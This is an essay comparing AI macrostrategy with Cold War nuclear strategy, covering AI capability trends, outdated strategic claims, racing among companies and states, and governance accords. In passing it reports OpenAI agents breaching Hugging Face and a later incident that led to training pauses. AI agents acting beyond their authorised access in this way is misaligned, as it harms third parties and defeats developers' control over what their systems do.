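Missile submarines deter because they are hard to find, and advances in detection may still change that. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), written at OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster by 2030. By the time the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that boat's life. The scenario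 is not a forecast, but it suggests that even the most settled premise in nuclear strategy depends on technology that is still developing.

### How fast AI is changing

Whether AI macrostrategy lacks a fixed premise of this kind depends on how fast AI systems are changing and whether the changes affect what strategists conclude.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long each one takes skilled people. They then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which they call the system's time horizon. A system with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert five hours, though the system may need far less time.

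Time horizons have grown faster than well-informed people expected. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20. By early March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. She did not take the score literally, because METR, where she now works, had so few very long tasks that its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

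In November METR published a new version with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance that horizons would exceed about a working week by the end of December.

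METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for the roughness of many of METR's estimates of how long people need for its tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92.

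The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, shows a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, nobody can say how much better a system is when it gains 14 points. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. Claims that progress is exponential, or that it has stalled, may partly reflect the scale used.

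Anthropic's AI systems seem to be improving faster than before. METR spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports its main estimate, that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also cannot check most of it, since METR's researchers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

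Almost all of these figures come from tasks with checkable answers, and AI systems do much worse at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also makes this criticism, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. It argues that real tasks are messier than test tasks and that the gap between the two is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

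OpenAI's figures support much of this. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

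But the same data show fast change. In March the agents succeeded at 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded at 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, though at METR's pace it would have nearly quadrupled. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder or easier tasks as the agents improved. By this measure, AI systems in real use are well behind the charts but still changing at a speed that would be remarkable in most technologies.

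AI systems lag most in judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

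### Strategy claims that stopped being true

Fast progress in AI matters to macrostrategy only if it undermines macrostrategists' conclusions, as a working missile defence would have undermined those of nuclear strategists. One way to find out whether it does is to check old strategy writing against what happened later.

One example is *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a forum post by NickGabs that the mirror site GreaterWrong dates to 15 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The post argues that more people should combine forecasts about AI into complete plans of action. It argues that this had become easier because short timelines are easier to forecast than long ones and because key parts of the picture had started to become clear. It lists those parts, which makes it unusually easy to check.

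One of them was the number of companies that could build AGI. The author believed that only a handful had the money and the intention, and named DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta's laboratory FAIR and Google Brain. Because few others had joined the race in the previous five years, the author expected one of these to win. The claim that only a handful would compete has held up fairly well, but the list soon went out of date. Google merged Brain into DeepMind three months later, and Elon Musk founded xAI in the same year. The Indian Express names xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that responded when Anthropic's chief executive called for frontier developers to slow down. A plan that depended on influencing a few named laboratories would have needed revising within the year.

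The author also thought China was "increasingly unlikely to beat the US to AGI" because of American industrial policy, short timelines and China's political troubles. Nobody has built AGI, so this could still prove right. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that scored close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model on several tests. After that, analysts could no longer safely plan on an American lead, even if it was still the most likely outcome.

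The claim about what AI systems are has aged worst. The author wrote that language models were perhaps better understood as "simulators" than as agents, meaning that they imitate text without pursuing goals of their own. The author concluded from this that such models could help with safety research without posing the danger that more agent-like systems would. Companies have since turned language models into agents that run for hours, and these agents now do part of the research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents were involved in a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its researchers moved more of their effort into safety afterwards. The author's conclusion may still be right for other reasons, but the original reason no longer holds.

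The claim that AGI was "primarily bottlenecked by compute", or computing power, needs amending. Pruet and colleagues describe how, in autumn 2024, developers found that models improve with more computing power for reasoning before they answer, as well as with more for training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Computing power still matters a great deal, but a company with less of it for training now has more ways to compete than the author could have known.

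Perhaps half of the post's main claims about the world still stand as written after nearly four years. The author also changed one view for reasons other than changes in the technology. Asked in the comments how quickly AI would go from unremarkable to dominant, the author first said about a year or two, but later withdrew this and gave a median of about three and a half years. People revise strategic judgements for many reasons, so we should not attribute all of the turnover to changes in the technology.

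Some judgements go out of date much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. OpenAI had launched the system on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The versions tested lacked the safeguards that the public versions have. Afterwards, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

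### A model of turnover

A simple model shows what this kind of expiry does to a field. Suppose there are N questions, and at any time researchers have answers to K of them that still hold. Each year they answer a share r of the open questions, while a share d of the existing answers expires because the facts have changed. The change in K over a year is r(N − K) − dK. When K stops changing, the two parts are equal, and

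K = rN / (r + d)

Suppose researchers answer 30 percent of the open questions each year (r = 0.3), and that 5 percent of answers expire each year in a slow-changing field and 50 percent in a fast-changing one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Slow-changing field (d = 0.05) | Fast-changing field (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered after 1 year | 30% | 30% |
| After 2 years | 49.5% | 36% |
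| After 3 years | 62% | 37% |
| After 10 years | 85% | 37.5% |
| Long-run level | 86% | 37.5% |
| Answers replaced each year, as a share of all questions | 4% | 19% |

In both fields the number of answered questions eventually levels off. Judged by that number alone, both would seem to have settled, and the fast-changing field would seem to settle sooner, because it levels off after two or three years. But in the slow-changing field an answer lasts 20 years on average, so someone who learned the subject in 1970 would find most of it familiar in 1980. In the fast-changing field an answer lasts two years on average, and because of this churn researchers replace about a fifth of the whole subject every year just to keep the number of answers level.

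We can also use the model to measure the difference, by checking how much strategy writing from several years ago still holds rather than counting new ideas. If half of the claims in the 2023 post still hold after four years, d is about 0.16, which would put the long-run level at about 65 percent. One post is far too small a sample for an estimate, and somebody else might mark its claims differently. Still, the result falls between those for the two invented fields, which seems about right. A larger sample, marked by people with no stake in the answer, would be better evidence of whether the field is slowing down than most opinions are.

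The model's main weakness is that it treats all answers alike. In nuclear strategy, conclusions about what makes a balance stable hardly expired, while estimates of how many missiles would survive an attack expired every few years. AI macrostrategy probably has both lasting and short-lived answers too. The idea of a crucial consideration does not depend on any particular system, and neither does the argument that a dangerous race becomes harder to stop when the racers are close together. Claims about which company leads, what current systems are like, and how long there is to prepare go out of date quickly.

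Many strategic claims last longer if they are made conditional. "If capability comes mainly from computing power, the largest companies have an advantage" is as true now as it was in 2023. A field could collect such statements and settle as nuclear strategy did, while its advice about what to do next kept changing with the facts. But macrostrategists want to say where effort should go now, and for that they have to know which conditions hold. Giving such advice was easier for a nuclear strategist in 1966, who could recommend protecting the retaliatory force without knowing much about the next missile.

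### Whether AI will find a fixed point

There are two good replies to the argument from speed.

AI capability may level off. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, expected the growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent jump to about tenfold a year to a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems by rewarding success. Once that spending made up a large part of the total, it could no longer grow so much faster than the rest. In November 2026 the reported pace was still about tenfold a year, but the forecast also covers 2027. The weak results on judgement also suggest that capability may level off. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and companies may run short of such tasks before their systems become good at other kinds.

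If AI progress levelled off, AI macrostrategy would still settle, only later. In the model, when a fast-changing field suddenly becomes a slow-changing one, with d falling from 0.5 to 0.05, the share of answered questions rises from 37.5 percent to about 80 percent within five years. An AI macrostrategy that settled in the 2030s, after AI had slowed down, would look much like nuclear strategy ten years after Castle Bravo.

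The yield of nuclear weapons leveled off because governments stopped wanting bigger bombs, not because physicists reached a limit. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, and its designers could have made it more powerful. But there was nothing left to destroy with bigger bombs, and as accuracy improved, governments built smaller ones. There is no obvious point at which the owner of an AI system would similarly stop wanting improvements, because a system that does better research or planning is worth more to its owner.

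The other reply is that superintelligence is such a point. On this view, the details of a system no longer matter beyond some level of ability. A system that can outthink all of humanity at almost everything would succeed at whatever it was aiming for, and making it ten times more capable would change the outcome as little as a second hydrogen bomb would change the fate of a city. If so, strategists can work out now what follows from superintelligence and ignore the systems that come before it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did much of its reasoning this way, years before language models were any good.

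Brodie's example gives this reply some support, because it shows that careful people can sometimes see a fixed point before a technology reaches it. He described the saturation of destructive power in 1946, when one country had a few bombs and nobody had tested a hydrogen weapon. Later events confirmed his reasoning and mostly made the numbers more precise.

But Brodie reasoned from bombs that had already destroyed two cities, and his readers could agree on what a bomb does, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligent system. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior officials and national security experts and found that AI's future characteristics are unclear enough to support incompatible visions of the security landscape. More importantly, the hydrogen bomb put both sides in the same position. Each could destroy the other, and this symmetry made the stable balance possible. One company or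 state might get superintelligence first, and what followed would depend on whether the system did what its makers wanted, how long the lead lasted and what the others did in the meantime. Macrostrategists disagree about these matters, so they would not learn much from reaching the fixed point alone.

Even a correct account of where AI will end up would leave most of the field's questions open, because people have to decide what to do before then. A funder choosing between projects in 2027 needs to know how long the current systems will take to improve, which of their weaknesses will last, and who will own the next ones. Those answers go out of date quickly. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how a single report from METR led many people to revise their timelines. If superintelligence is the fixed point, the field's answers will probably change fastest just before it arrives, when the systems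 are changing most and the decisions are most urgent.

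## Who decides: two governments, or many companies and states

American nuclear strategists wrote mostly for their own government about its contest with the Soviet Union. AI strategists have to consider half a dozen leading companies, the US and Chinese governments, and a changing list of smaller developers. If having only two main players helped nuclear strategy settle, AI macrostrategy may settle later or in a different way.

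### Why two players make a theory easier

Strategists could build a theory of deterrence without knowing much about what Soviet leaders wanted. Some thought Moscow meant to dominate the world and others thought it mainly wanted security, but on either view its leaders preferred survival to a war that would destroy their country. Hydrogen bombs were so destructive that the theory could rest on this preference alone, so it needed little revision after Stalin's death in 1953 and Khrushchev's fall in 1964.

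Having two players also kept the mathematics simple. Suppose a government fears a surprise attack and is deciding whether to strike first. Let a be its losses if it strikes first and the enemy retaliates with whatever survives, b its losses if the enemy strikes first, and q its estimate of the chance that the enemy will strike. On average, waiting costs it q × b and striking costs it a, so it does better to wait as long as

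q < a/b

If the enemy's missiles are easy to destroy, a is small. With a = 20 and b = 100, a government should strike if it puts the chance of an attack above 20 percent. If the enemy has a secure second strike, a might be 95, and the government should wait unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming. The model leaves out a great deal, including the dispute between the two governments, but it reduces the main question of the golden age to one ratio for each side, and later analysts could work on estimating a and b.

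The strategists also had one main customer, which until 1961 was mostly the Air Force. Then Robert McNamara became secretary of defense and brought RAND people into the Pentagon, where Hitch took charge of the budget and Enthoven's staff compared weapons. They could turn the idea of a secure second strike into a number of submarines and hardened silos. By the mid-1960s McNamara's standard was that the surviving forces should be able to kill roughly a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry. After that, much of the argument in Washington was about quantities.

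### One owner, but five nuclear powers

The American government controlled the technology as well as the doctrine. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned practically all the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it. No company could hold a patent on a nuclear weapon. Information about weapon design was secret from the moment someone thought of it, and anyone who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could run power reactors under licence, but weapons stayed a government monopoly. Private companies did much of the work, but under government contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford but could not decide to make more plutonium or sell it to someone else.

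The other half of the usual picture, a contest between two states, is less accurate. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, so there were five nuclear powers by the end of the golden age. But historians estimate that in 1965 the United States had about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 6,000, together about 99 percent of the total. Britain had a few hundred, and France and China had a few dozen between them.

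Allies influenced strategy far more than their arsenals would suggest. The French general Pierre Gallois argued that a small country can deter a large one with a small force, because the attacker has less to gain. In the deterrence formula, an attack on France has a lower G than an attack on the United States, so a lower D is enough to prevent it. McNamara disliked this conclusion, and in a 1962 speech he called small independent forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Allies could also keep using ideas that theorists had rejected. The historian Ferguson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that academic strategists never accepted Kissinger's theory of limited nuclear war, but that it became integral to NATO's plans for defending Europe.

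The armed services lobbied for theories that suited their weapons. The Navy's Polaris submarines were hard to find, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and many naval officers favoured a modest force aimed at cities. The Air Force had the bombers and most of the land-based missiles, and leaned towards attacking Soviet weapons, which required many more bombers and missiles. In the late 1950s Air Force intelligence gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Eisenhower warned in his farewell address that year about the influence of the "military-industrial complex".

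Two states had nearly all the power, but many more people shaped the strategy. The armed services and contractors did not make the theory much more complicated, because they were competing for shares of one government's budget. A president or secretary of defense could end their arguments, as McNamara often did.

The questions that strategists settled are better evidence that the number of players mattered. They found a lasting answer for two governments that threatened only each other, but reached a stalemate over the American promise to protect Western Europe, which involved a third party. Many West Germans wanted NATO to threaten nuclear war early, because a long conventional war would destroy their country even if NATO won. The Americans wanted to delay the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it would put their own cities at risk. NATO's 1967 strategy, flexible response, satisfied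 both by staying vague about when nuclear weapons would be used.

A third power of equal strength would have upset even the two-player result. If two countries with 1,000 missiles each attack a third, and every missile has an even chance of destroying a silo, the victim keeps 250 missiles, half of what an attack by one country would have left it. If each country builds enough missiles to face both rivals, it will look threatening to each of them. But a country that attacks one rival uses up its missiles and is then exposed to the other, which is a good reason not to attack. Which effect is stronger depends on what each government expects the bystander to do, which the ratio a/b doesn't include. China's rapid warhead production has reopened a question that looked settled for two players, and American strategists are now working on it, though the physics of the weapons has hardly changed.

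### Companies set the pace and the safeguards

The people who decide how fast to develop AI, and with what precautions, mostly work for private companies. Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one between the United States and China and the other among about five companies, though he allows that there could be as few as two companies or as many as a dozen. He writes that the American government has deliberately chosen not to regulate AI. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI, and a presidential order in June only invited some developers to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release.

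Companies therefore set much of the strategy in their own documents. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments to add safeguards as its models become more capable, in September 2023. Under earlier versions, according to Semafor, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, drops that pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

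Anthropic kept all of its existing protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. But some stricter measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding RAND standard for protecting models against theft. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since 8 July and was the fourth numbered update in less than five months. An analyst whose plan relied on the pledge to pause would have had to start again.

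As far as outsiders know, OpenAI also decided on its own when to begin and end its pauses in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training that prepares models for release. After another incident in September, it said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. In November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

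Employees have also tried to influence these decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories had signed "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Those scientists could not have stopped a test, but some of the 2026 signatories run the companies that would have to slow down.

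### What more kinds of player do to a theory

A simple model shows why a company may race even if it would like everyone to slow down. Suppose n companies contribute equally to the risk of a disaster that would hurt them all, and unrestrained development exposes each to an expected harm of 5. A company that pauses alone reduces its expected harm by 5/n but loses 3 by falling behind its rivals. With two companies, the reduction is 2.5, which is less than the loss, so neither pauses. With five, it is only 1, and it keeps shrinking as the number of companies grows. If all of them paused together, each would avoid the whole harm of 5 and none would fall behind.

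This is a standard collective action problem, and nuclear strategists would have recognised it. In AI, however, people disagree about the numbers and even about their signs. Anthropic argues that a careful company makes the world more dangerous by pausing alone, which would make the 5/n negative. Karnofsky thinks too many companies have no wish to slow down, which in effect means he believes they put the harm close to zero, in which case even a joint pause would not appeal to them. Each company may have its own figures, which outsiders cannot see, whereas deterrence theorists only had to assume that governments wanted to survive.

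Hatz describes a richer model, by Stafford and colleagues, that combines the fear of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, in which rivals don't know how close they are to the goal and the first to reach it gains a large advantage. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Investment in safety can also increase the risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. This result has no obvious counterpart in the work on nuclear stability, in which a more secure retaliatory force made everyone safer.

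Commercial motives make the companies' figures change quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which was in the news on 29 September. The prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions, while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Nuclear contractors also wanted money, but the government paid them for filling its orders, whereas an AI company can lose customers, staff and investors by slowing down for a few months.

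Companies also spend money to influence the rules. Ferguson reports that a political committee supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $125 million in a year and argues that AI rules would help China. This resembles the lobbying Eisenhower complained about, but the AI companies are trying to influence who will control them, a question Congress answered for nuclear weapons in 1946.

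Strategic advice also has to suit several audiences. Wohlstetter's advice to protect the retaliatory force was good for the Air Force, and American strategists could even hope that the Soviet Union would follow it. If a macrostrategist advises slowing AI development, a company that follows the advice alone may fall behind, and companies that follow it together may violate American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. According to a Lawfare article, a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A Chinese official may suspect that the advice is meant to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites a similar reading of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected partly because it looked like an attempt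 to lock in American dominance.

### Copies and competitors

The number of players in AI is not fixed either. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the models. One such model, DeepSeek's R1, came out about six weeks after the full release of OpenAI's o1, which it nearly matched. In autumn 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is a year old, and it understates the lead of closed-model companies, which often use better systems internally before releasing them. For comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven, France fifteen and China nineteen.

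But someone who downloads a powerful model cannot necessarily train the next one, because training the most capable systems takes so much computing power that few developers can do it. The number of players therefore depends on the threat model, meaning who causes the harm and how. Everyone with a copy counts if the danger is a criminal group using AI to attack a power grid, whereas only a few companies and governments count if the danger is one developer reaching superintelligence and using it to take power. Theory about a developer taking power could settle while theory about criminal attacks kept changing with every new release.

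China, one of the two leading AI states, also wants more people to have copies of AI models. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), Xi Jinping has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, partly to give developing nations an alternative to expensive Western systems. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in keeping the number of nuclear states small, and Hatz relays the argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only then. The United States and China do not share an interest in limiting the spread of AI. China might change its mind if its own models became the most capable, since the leading country has more to lose by giving its systems away.

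### Whether AI could become a contest between two states

If AI becomes as important to national power as many strategists expect, governments will probably not leave it to companies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some companies are also asking for more state control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to block dangerous ones. Critics, however, suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that protect its own position.

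*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats competition over AGI mainly as a contest between the United States and China, as do most of the Americans who favour racing. On this view, only two players may matter. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the case for racing into four claims: AI could give one state a decisive advantage, the United States could gain that advantage soon enough to make racing worthwhile, American dominance would be good, and racing remains the best option once rivals react. If the second claim is false, he argues, the race could leave both countries in a standoff like the nuclear one. Theorists could then reuse much of the work on nuclear strategy. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence by threatened sabotage, already tries to do this.

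But the theory still needs an account of what the second player wants, and the evidence on this is weak. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mateusz reached a similar conclusion in early 2025, when the Chinese leadership seemed mostly interested in particular uses of AI. Both warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears. Nuclear strategists could be wrong about Soviet aims and still be right about deterrence, but advice about racing may be wrong if it is based on a mistaken view of China's aims.

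Events since September only partly support the two-state view. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary. The government does not appoint the auditor, there is no common method of testing, and the companies will draw up the standards among themselves. Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

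Five days later Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Giving the job to an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter, but the task force has so far worked with the companies rather than taken control of them. On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories and announced that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. These commitments make the accord more concrete, but the companies still write the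 standards and choose who checks them.

The two governments have also started to talk. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that it would cover how to test advanced models before release, and that the two sides would set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

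The warning channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But none of the steps Bessent described limits what either country's companies may build, so for now the two governments are managing the risk of accidents between them and leaving the pace of development to competition. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, and Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

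Government control could fall between the 1946 monopoly and the present accord. One model is the licensing of private reactors after 1954, under which companies build and compete but a public agency can refuse permission. The government would then be a decisive player among several, and a theory would still have to explain how companies respond to its rules. Full state ownership would be much harder than in 1946, when the government had already paid for nearly all of the atomic industry and had no private owners to buy out.

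If governments did take over AI development, macrostrategy research might instead decline for lack of access. RAND's analysts had security clearances and worked with secret data on bases and weapons, yet they could still publish their general ideas. AI macrostrategists mostly work outside government and depend on what companies and testing bodies choose to publish. A government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably cut them off from information about the newest systems. The published field could then settle within a few years because few people still worked on it, while officials with clearances continued the research where nobody outside could check it.

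## Whether the danger is agreed

Governments and companies do not all plan around the same danger from AI, whereas nuclear strategists agreed from the start on what they were trying to prevent. Their agreement was narrower than people tend to remember, but it kept part of the field's advice stable through decades of argument about everything else.

### What Hiroshima settled

The city of Hiroshima estimates that about 140,000 people had died there by the end of 1945, from one bomb dropped by a single aircraft. American and British survey teams arrived within weeks. The physicist William Penney worked out the strength of the blast from objects it had bent and crushed. In 1946 *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors, and by 1950 the American government had published a handbook that engineers could use to estimate the blast, heat and radiation at any distance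 from a given bomb.

Some people doubted the evidence at first. The aircraft designer Alexander de Seversky wrote in *Reader's Digest* in 1946 that a bomb like those dropped on Japan would have done no more damage to New York than a large conventional one, because Japanese cities burned so easily. But engineers could measure the effects he disputed, and the hydrogen bomb soon made his point irrelevant.

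Nearly all later discoveries about nuclear weapons made nuclear war look worse, so nobody had to reverse advice that assumed it would be terrible. In 1954 fallout from the Castle Bravo test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the area the Americans had closed. Scientists recognized the effect of nuclear war on the climate later still.

Soviet leaders had reached the same view of the harm. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a study that a Pentagon contractor finished in 1995, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons specialists. The Soviet defence ministry concluded in a 1968 study that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. During an exercise in 1972, officers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million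 Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. According to a general who was there, when they asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a button, he trembled and asked whether it was definitely only an exercise.

### What the strategists went on disputing

Americans could not see into that room, and they went on arguing about what Soviet leaders wanted and whether they thought they could win. Paul Nitze, who had held senior posts in foreign and defence policy since the Truman administration, took the pessimistic side in the January 1976 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, explains his reasoning.

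The Soviet Union was building enough heavy missiles to destroy America's land-based ones while killing relatively few civilians. It could then tell the president to surrender. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but he would be using them against cities that the Soviet government had already evacuated, and the remaining Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities. A president was very unlikely to surrender, but Nitze thought the mere possibility would encourage Soviet leaders to take risks all over the world, because the Americans might be the ones to back down in the next crisis like the one over Cuba.

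In July 1976 Nitze put this case to Jimmy Carter, the Democratic nominee for president. He cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American forces hit by a first strike could kill only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population in retaliation. McNamara's standard had been about a quarter of the population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, replied that Nitze was describing a worst case and that his assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting were doubtful.

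More facts did not help much, because they fitted both views. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on shelters and evacuation plans, which Nitze took as preparation for fighting a nuclear war. In the mid-1970s a joint committee of the U.S. Congress asked whether the programme came from a willingness to wage such a war or from fear of American strength, either of which would have produced the same shelters.

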